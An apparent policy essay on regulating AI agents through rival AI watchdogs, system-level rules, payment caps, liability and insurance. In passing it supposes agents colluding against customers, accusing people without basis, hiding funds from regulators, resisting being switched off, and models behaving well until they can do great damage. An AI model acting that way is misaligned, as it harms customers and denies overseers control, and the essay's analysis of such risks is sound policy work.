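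The AIs would then compete to expose one another's misconduct, and earn memory, processing power or other resources for doing so. Humans wouldn't have to define every kind of misconduct in advance. Brin argues that rivalry between lawyers, companies and scientists has restrained powerful people better than anything else, and that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs. He made the same argument in January 2026, calling reciprocal competition "the only method that ever tamed human predators" (Brin, 2026).

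Brin doubts that regulation alone would work, because legislatures are slow and some countries and companies will opt out. But his own scheme needs a register, because somebody has to issue the names, make sure that one AI doesn't hold 50 of them and record where each home is. The scheme also needs somebody to judge accusations and hand out the rewards, and Brin declines to say what the courts would look like. His proposal is better understood as a way to enforce registration than as an alternative to it.

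The AIs might also collude. Suppose two shopping agents each gain $1,000 a month by steering customers to overpriced dealers. If they expect the arrangement to last two years, each stands to gain $24,000 by keeping quiet, more than the $10,000 reward for exposing the other. They may not need an explicit agreement. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, prices in Germany's fuel market rose without explicit coordination when pricing algorithms began to react to each other. The economist Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software.

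When readers raised this worry, Brin asked why they assumed that clever AIs would conspire, and suggested that they were imagining what they would do themselves. This is a weak answer because the fuel algorithms had no human motives.

Competition law offers a better example. In 1993 the US Justice Department began to guarantee immunity to the first company that reported a cartel before an investigation had started, and applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Each cartel member had to fear that another would confess first. The same fear could break up a group of colluding AIs, especially a large one. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of confessing in a given month, a group of two has a 90 per cent chance of lasting the month, but a group of ten has only a 60 per cent chance.

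That calculation assumes the members decide independently. If a thousand AIs with different names and homes all ran on the same model, they would probably all confess or all keep quiet. In an older essay, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin called for a diversity of types, designs and minds. Separate names alone would not produce that diversity, but a register could help by recording which model each AI runs on.

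Equal strength is harder to arrange. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) argues that how a society allocates agents could redistribute people's power to pursue their goals. A bank that can afford 10,000 of the best agents will find more faults in its rivals than a café owner with one cheap agent can find in the bank. Brin's rewards would make this worse. If each successful accusation earned an AI 5 per cent more computing power, 15 successes would double its computing power and help it win the next case.

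In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), Brin suggests that an AI that grows large and behaves well should earn the right to reproduce by splitting into smaller AIs that can compete fairly. He calls this part tricky. Someone would have to measure each AI's strength and decide when it had to split, and the new AIs would share their parent's habits and perhaps its loyalties. Brin agrees with a reader that competition needs rules and referees. He also accepts that some AIs will cheat, and says that at some point people must trust their children. That is a lot to ask when people can't yet check whether AIs are trustworthy.

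The experiments also cast some doubt on Brin's proposal. Agents that reviewed one another's work did not reliably catch safety problems, and agents in larger groups did less. Accusations would also need checking. In the group-order setting, more than half of the Claude teams' runs included at least one claim about a person that the agent had no basis for, according to an AI judge whose verdicts Paliskara and colleagues did not check against human ones. However, the reviewers in the sepsis task were colleagues who had nothing to gain from finding a fault. Nobody has yet shown whether rivals competing for a prize would do better or just make up more accusations.

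### Rules for the whole ecosystem

Torrance and Tomlinson (2025), in *Agents in a Tangled Bank*, start from environmental law. They argue that agents operate within ecosystems that include other agents, people, institutions, plants and animals, so the law should keep its rules for individual agents and add rules for the whole system. They propose a set of principles for doing this. With David Filippi, they later argued that advanced AIs may need to take part in their own governance and respond to harmful AI developments (Filippi, Tomlinson and Torrance, 2026, *The Law and AI as an "Apex Collaborator"*), a position close to Brin's.

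The strongest reason for system-level rules is that agents that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. Nobody could have found the fault in the German fuel market by testing one station's algorithm, because it did no harm until it interacted with another station's algorithm. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) likewise warns of failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

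In 1972 the ecologist Robert May studied this problem mathematically. He considered a community of S species in which each pair interacts with probability C, and the interactions have a typical strength σ relative to each species' tendency to return to its normal numbers. If the interactions are random, a large community is likely to be stable only if σ√(SC) is less than 1. With σ at 0.1 and C at 0.5, the limit is 200 species. Beyond that, a small disturbance tends to grow, even though no individual species has changed. This shows why the number of agents and the links between them can matter as much as their individual quality, but a regulator couldn't use the formula to decide how many agents to admit, because interactions in markets aren't random.

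*The ecology of AI risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) goes further and derives three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems. A regulator could use these indicators to decide when to look more closely, but a law also has to specify who must do what.

Stock markets provide a working example. On 6 May 2010, trading programs helped push American share prices down by about 9 per cent and most of the way back up within an hour. Regulators then made exchanges pause trading in any share whose price moved too far too quickly. The rule applies to every trader, human or software, and nobody has to examine the programs first. A similar rule for shopping agents might require a marketplace to pause sales of a product when orders suddenly reach 50 times the normal level.

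The same example shows how a general rule can go wrong. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times. Many of the pauses affected funds that hold a basket of shares, which made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth. Regulators were later able to adjust the rule because exchanges keep detailed records and a regulator has authority over all of them.

The open internet has no such authority. In the two experiments, the remedies that worked best needed someone who could appoint a lead, instruct every agent or change the platform. Paliskara and colleagues note that a lead won't always be available in systems that arise on their own. The ecosystem approach therefore looks most promising inside marketplaces, exchanges and company networks, where an operator can set rules and be held responsible for them.

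It would also need a clear definition of harm. Sagoff's complaint that harm to nature is too vague to enforce would apply even more strongly to "harm to the agent ecosystem". A limit on sudden surges in orders avoids the problem because a marketplace can measure them.

### Limits on payments

An agent usually needs money to do anything on a large scale, so payment systems are a good place to apply rules to many agents at once. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that agents should have to pass compliance checks before making transactions, that rules should limit the kinds of transaction they can make, and that banks should have procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. They worry mainly that an agent could gather a fortune faster than regulators could react, either on a criminal's orders or for its own ends. New payment standards for agents make transactions easier to trace, but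 don't address this risk.

The spending limit in the café owner's agent profile works only if a dealer checks it. If her bank also caps the agent's card at $1,000, it will decline the $9,600 payment for the chairs even if nobody has looked at the profile. The bank can enforce the cap without knowing how the agent works or relying on a penalty to deter it. But the cap protects the owner more than the furniture dealer. If he delivers on credit and asks for payment later, he will already have handed over the 120 chairs when the card is declined. He would have to take payment first, or rely on the rules on liability and insurance to cover the loss.

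The experiments support this version best. Like the check that stopped agents from placing a group order before they had read their messages, a card limit blocks an action at the last moment without relying on the agent's judgement. A card limit would not have prevented the missed sepsis cases, because the agents' mistake there did not involve a payment.

A spending limit on each agent is easy to evade by using more agents. A hundred agents capped at $1,000 each can spend $100,000. Criminals do something similar with cash. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals split large sums into smaller ones, which Congress made a crime in 1986. A limit on agents would have to apply to the total spent for each principal, and banks could enforce it only if they knew which agents belonged to which principal. So this version, like Brin's, depends on some form of registration,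 though banks already hold much of the information.

Strict limits might also drive agents to cryptocurrencies. Hadfield and colleagues consider this especially dangerous because anyone can open a crypto wallet without proving who they are, nobody can reverse a payment, and there is little oversight. A rogue agent could earn money in the informal economy and hide it in cryptocurrencies. Honest owners might also switch to them if ordinary payments became too slow or expensive for their agents, and regulators would then lose sight of those owners too.

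The danger is real but limited, because few furniture dealers accept cryptocurrency, and in many countries the exchanges that convert it into ordinary money have to identify their customers. The companies that issue the largest dollar-linked coins can also freeze them, and have done so for the police. The bigger gap is in computing power, which an agent can buy from some hosts with cryptocurrency, without converting it first. Regulating those hosts would probably achieve more than tightening the limit on card payments.

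Hadfield and colleagues think economy-wide identity checks would be too burdensome. They suggest that developers instead train agents to refuse unregulated currencies, or to use cryptocurrency only when a human explicitly tells them to. This would stop many accidents, but a criminal could give that instruction, or retrain an open-weight model to drop the refusal. This training also changes the agent rather than its environment, and somebody would have to test each model to see whether it had worked.

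## When do liability and insurance work better than checks at entry?

A spending cap on the café owner's card doesn't help a furniture dealer who has already delivered 120 chairs on credit, but he can sue. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. It gives the café owner, the firm that sold her the agent and the laboratory that trained its model a reason to prevent the mistake, and no official has to examine the agent first.

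### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell asked when a society should rely on lawsuits after an accident and when it should regulate beforehand. His answer depends on who knows most about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it and is likely to be sued, and what each system costs to run.

Private firms know more than officials about most of the mistakes an agent makes. The firm behind the shopping agent can learn from its logs how often the agent misreads a quantity, and if it has to pay for those errors, it will use that knowledge to reduce them without being told to. The café owner knows what she ordered but can't inspect the software, and the laboratory knows how its model performed in tests but not what every customer will build on it. Officials may know more about a few dangers, such as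 which steps in making a biological weapon are hardest, because governments keep much of that information secret.

AI companies vary widely in their ability to pay claims. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors, while a start-up that sells shopping agents might not survive a claim for $1 million. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that a party that can't pay in full for the harm it may cause takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and the AI-run company with $1,000 in its account is an extreme case of it.

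The dealer also has to find someone to sue, and a laboratory is much easier to find than the owner of an unfamiliar agent. Even victims who know whom to sue may not bother. If a faulty agent overcharges 10,000 people by $40 each, they lose $400,000 in total, but nobody hires a lawyer to recover $40. The firm then has little reason to fix the fault, even if the repair is cheap. A class action or a regulator's fine can give it a reason.

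Liability costs little to administer until somebody is hurt, whereas a licensing agency has to examine every applicant. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives. In the earlier example, a million agents do an expected $10 million of damage a year. If every victim recovered in full, the lawsuits would cost at least $10 million on top of the compensation, compared with $50 million to certify every agent. Liability loses this cost advantage for frontier models, because there are so few of them to examine.

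Shavell thought that societies broadly make the right choice, leaving everyday accidents mainly to the courts and directly restricting activities that seriously threaten health or the environment. By the same reasoning, courts can deal with an AI agent's mistaken order for chairs, but a regulator is needed for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he found that using both is generally best, because regulators lack knowledge that firms have, and liability does too little to deter firms that can't pay damages or can escape a suit.

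### How a court would decide who pays

Shavell distinguishes two basic liability rules. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for it. Under negligence, which courts use far more often, they pay only if they took less care than they should have. If courts make no mistakes, both rules lead a firm to the same level of care, at which any further precaution would cost more than the harm it prevented.

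Strict liability is easier to apply to AI than negligence, because a judge doesn't need a standard of care, and nobody has yet agreed on one for agents. It also makes a firm consider how many agents to run. Suppose a firm takes every reasonable precaution, and each of its million agents still does $2 of damage a year while earning $1 of profit. Under negligence, the firm earns $1 million and strangers bear $2 million in losses. Under strict liability, the firm would have to raise its price to cover the damage, and customers who didn't value the agent that much would drop it.

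However, a dealer who can always recover his losses has no reason to check an agent's spending limit before shipping the chairs. The usual solution is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a dealer who skipped an easy check could recover nothing.

The European Union's new product liability rules apply to software, including AI, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective product has to pay even if it was not careless. But only individuals can claim, for injury, damaged property or lost data, so the dealer would have to rely on other law to recover his business losses.

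### A precaution that costs $600,000

Suppose a firm's agents have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 million a year. A monitoring system that costs $600,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.02 per cent and the expected harm to $200,000. The system prevents $800,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying.

But the firm has only $100 million in assets and can't lose more than that. For its owners, the system cuts the expected loss from $100,000 a year to $20,000. They would spend $600,000 to save $80,000, so they decline. The firm would need at least $750 million in assets before the threat of a lawsuit alone made the system worth its price.

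Insurance can restore the incentive. If the firm insures against the full $1 billion and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the system cuts the premium from $1 million a year to $200,000. That $800,000 saving leads the firm to buy the system. The law would have to require the insurance, because the owners wouldn't choose to pay $1 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $100,000.

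The insurer must also be able to check that the system is running. If it can't, it has no basis for a discount, and a fully insured firm has little reason to be careful. Insurers call this moral hazard, and usually respond by making the customer bear part of the loss. An insurer that does check acts as a kind of private examiner, and if the law requires cover, a firm that no insurer accepts can't operate.

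There is some evidence that risk-based premiums work. Petrol stations in the United States must be able to pay for leaks from their underground tanks. Michigan moved its stations from a state fund to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks, while Illinois kept a fund that charged everyone alike. Haitao Yin, Alexander Pfaff and Howard Kunreuther estimated in 2011 that the change had cut leaks by more than 20 per cent. But insurers knew a great deal about how tanks fail, and they have much less experience with AI agents.

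The calculation so far assumes that victims can always trace the harm to the firm. If they can do so only half the time, the insurer expects to pay out half as much. The system then saves the firm only $400,000, so the owners decline again. The system pays for itself only if victims can trace at least 75 per cent of harms.

| Situation | Firm's yearly cost without the system | With the system | Saving | Worth $600,000 to the firm? |
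|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, all harms traced | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 | No |
| Full insurance, all harms traced | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 | Yes |
| Full insurance, half of harms traced | $500,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 | No |
| Full insurance, 75 per cent traced | $750,000 | $150,000 | $600,000 | Just |

A register can therefore make liability work where it would otherwise fail. If identifiers and providers' logs raised the share of harms that victims could trace from 50 to 80 per cent, the firm would buy the system. Society would gain $800,000 at a cost of $600,000, a net gain of $200,000, so the register would be worth having if it cost less than $200,000 a year for each such firm.

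Another remedy Shavell describes is to raise damages. If victims can trace only a fraction *q* of harms, a court can award 1/*q* times the harm. If half of harms are traced, the firm would owe $2 billion for a $1 billion accident, which would correct its incentive. But the court has to know *q*, and untraced harms are hard to count. The firm would also need twice as much insurance and would have a stronger motive to delete its logs. Better tracing seems safer where it is affordable.

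### Karnow's Turing Registry

Even when victims know which agents took part, a court still has to decide who is to blame. Karnow (1996), in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, thought that networks of agents would make this impossible. American courts generally hold a defendant liable only if its conduct was a "proximate cause" of the harm, which depends largely on what a reasonable person could have foreseen. For example, if a builder lays a weak foundation and an earthquake shakes loose a brick that kills a pedestrian, the court has to decide whether the earthquake was foreseeable enough for the builder to be liable.

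Karnow imagined an air traffic control system called Alef, made up of thousands of agents written by manufacturers, pilots, controllers and other agents. Agents would constantly join and leave the system and modify one another. If Alef steered an aircraft into a mountain, perhaps nobody would have done anything a reasonable person would have expected to cause a crash.

His Turing Registry would compensate victims without determining who was at fault. Suppose a developer submits an agent that books travel. The registry checks the agent for viruses and examines what it can decide alone, how well it obeys remote instructions and how quickly it shuts itself down after entering another network. It then quotes a premium based on the risk. Once the developer pays, the registry puts an encrypted mark in the agent, and airlines and hotels admit only agents with the mark. If the agent scrambles an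 airline's database, or reserves five floors of a hotel at Christmas as a precaution, the registry compensates the business after confirming only that a certified agent was involved.

Karnow expected the scheme to be self-enforcing, because businesses would not want to deal with uncertified agents. He also realised that an agent might rewrite itself until nobody could recognise it, so he proposed checking every message an agent sent for the mark.

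The pricing is the weakest part of the plan. Karnow would charge more for more intelligent agents because he assumed they are riskier. But in the experiments on teams of agents, the most capable model did not have the largest safety gap on every task. He would also charge more for agents that could reach power grids or nuclear plants, which makes more sense. Since the registry pays out regardless of fault, a developer pays for its own carelessness mainly through its premium. A premium based on intelligence would give the firm in the example no discount for its $600,000 monitoring system.

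The registry would also do little for bystanders. Karnow conceded that it might not cover a neighbourhood that lost its electricity because Alef had taken over the supply. It might also cap what it paid for each agent, site or event.

Courts can probably do more than he feared. Agents can automatically record what they do, and the many agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to one company. His argument better fits the German fuel market, where no single pricing program was at fault.

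### Weil's proposal and the insurers' caution

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, made a detailed case for liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would hold developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable, as courts already do with people who use explosives, and would require them to carry insurance. One advantage is that officials and developers don't first have to agree on how dangerous a model is. A developer that rightly considers its model safe will seldom have to pay damages.

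Weil proposes using punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, to address the risk of disasters too large for any developer to pay for. Courts would add them when a smaller accident shows that the developer was risking a much larger one. Suppose a developer's methods carry a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm that it couldn't pay for. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If the same methods cause a minor accident every two years on average, the court would add $20 million to each award.

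To do this, a court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so an accident that cost its victims $1 million would seldom support an extra $20 million. Shavell notes that American law sometimes forbids insurance against punitive damages, in which case a small developer might again be unable to pay. The method also can't protect against a danger that gives no warning, such as a model that behaves well until it can do enormous damage.

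Insurers have begun to cover some AI risks. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London started selling a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that can pay out when an AI tool performs much worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines a standard for agents with audits and insurance, which is close to what Karnow proposed.

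Other insurers would rather avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A rich firm whose policy excludes AI claims still has a strong reason to be careful, since it will pay for any harm itself, but a poor firm will be unable to pay the damages.

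Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are unrelated, it can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If all the firms use the same model and fail together, it may pay nothing for decades and then owe $10 billion. A register that recorded which model each product ran on would help insurers see and limit this risk. It could also help them offer cover at all, which may be a better reason to register products than any use officials would make of the entries.

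### Why penalties can't work on the agent itself

Liability and insurance act on people and companies. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains why the usual ways of controlling a human agent may not work on an AI. It quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "don't necessarily care about money". A developer could train an agent to value its own funds, but the agent might then put them ahead of its user's funds, which is the conflict that the law on human agents tries to prevent. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being switched off.

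Incentives also often address the wrong problem. They are suited to disloyalty, as when a salesman cheats his employer, but an AI agent that gives a customer the wrong refund policy may simply lack competence, which a fine or a bonus won't fix.

Monitoring is difficult because agents can act faster than people can follow, and because some of their work, such as running a shop, is hard to judge even when there is time to review it. Other AIs could monitor them, but Kolt warns that these may fail in the same ways and that people may trust the system too much. Even when monitoring identifies a problem, someone still has to act on it, and switching off the agent may be expensive if a business depends on it.

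This is a good argument against punishing agents, but a weaker one against making their owners and makers pay. Kolt himself favours liability for whoever can best prevent the harm and has the resources to repair it. In a case like the 120 chairs, that would often be the provider, which can change the product and probably has more money than the café owner. If the model caused the fault, it might be the laboratory instead.

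He warns against simply applying the rules for human agents to AI. Someone who hires a human agent is usually liable for the agent's wrongs only to the extent that they control the agent. With AI, that rule would reward a firm for supervising its agents less. Human specialists must also meet a higher standard of care than others. If the same applied to AI, wealthy laboratories might avoid building medical or legal agents and leave them to poorer firms, which would have less money to make them safe.

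Liability also has to influence a firm earlier when its agents act quickly. If an agent can place 1,000 wrong orders before anyone reads the first, fear of a lawsuit can prevent them only by making the firm more careful when it sets the agent's limits. A firm that didn't foresee the fault won't have set the right limit, however much it stands to lose.

### Harms nobody could pay for

American nuclear power stations need both a licence and insurance. In 2024 each site had to have $500 million of private cover, and if an accident cost more, all the operators would contribute to a pool of about $16 billion. The law caps their liability at roughly that total. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then nearly $190 billion, or about 12 times the American pool. Insurance gives operators a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but the American cover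 could not pay for one like Fukushima.

An epidemic could cost far more. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. That is more than 20 times the capital of the world's reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers), which Aon put at more than $700 billion in 2025.

Suppose a laboratory worth $100 billion has a one in 10,000 chance each year of releasing a model that helps someone cause an epidemic that does $16 trillion of harm. A precaution that halved the chance would prevent $800 million of expected harm a year but save the laboratory's owners only $5 million. Compulsory insurance couldn't close that gap, because insurers couldn't sell enough cover. Better tracing of the harm to its source wouldn't either, because a court that identified the laboratory could still collect less than 1 per cent of the loss.

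The case for checks at entry is strongest here, because an examiner can require the precaution while the laboratory can still take it. As with nuclear power, the law could also require a developer to insure against smaller accidents, up to the most that insurers would cover.
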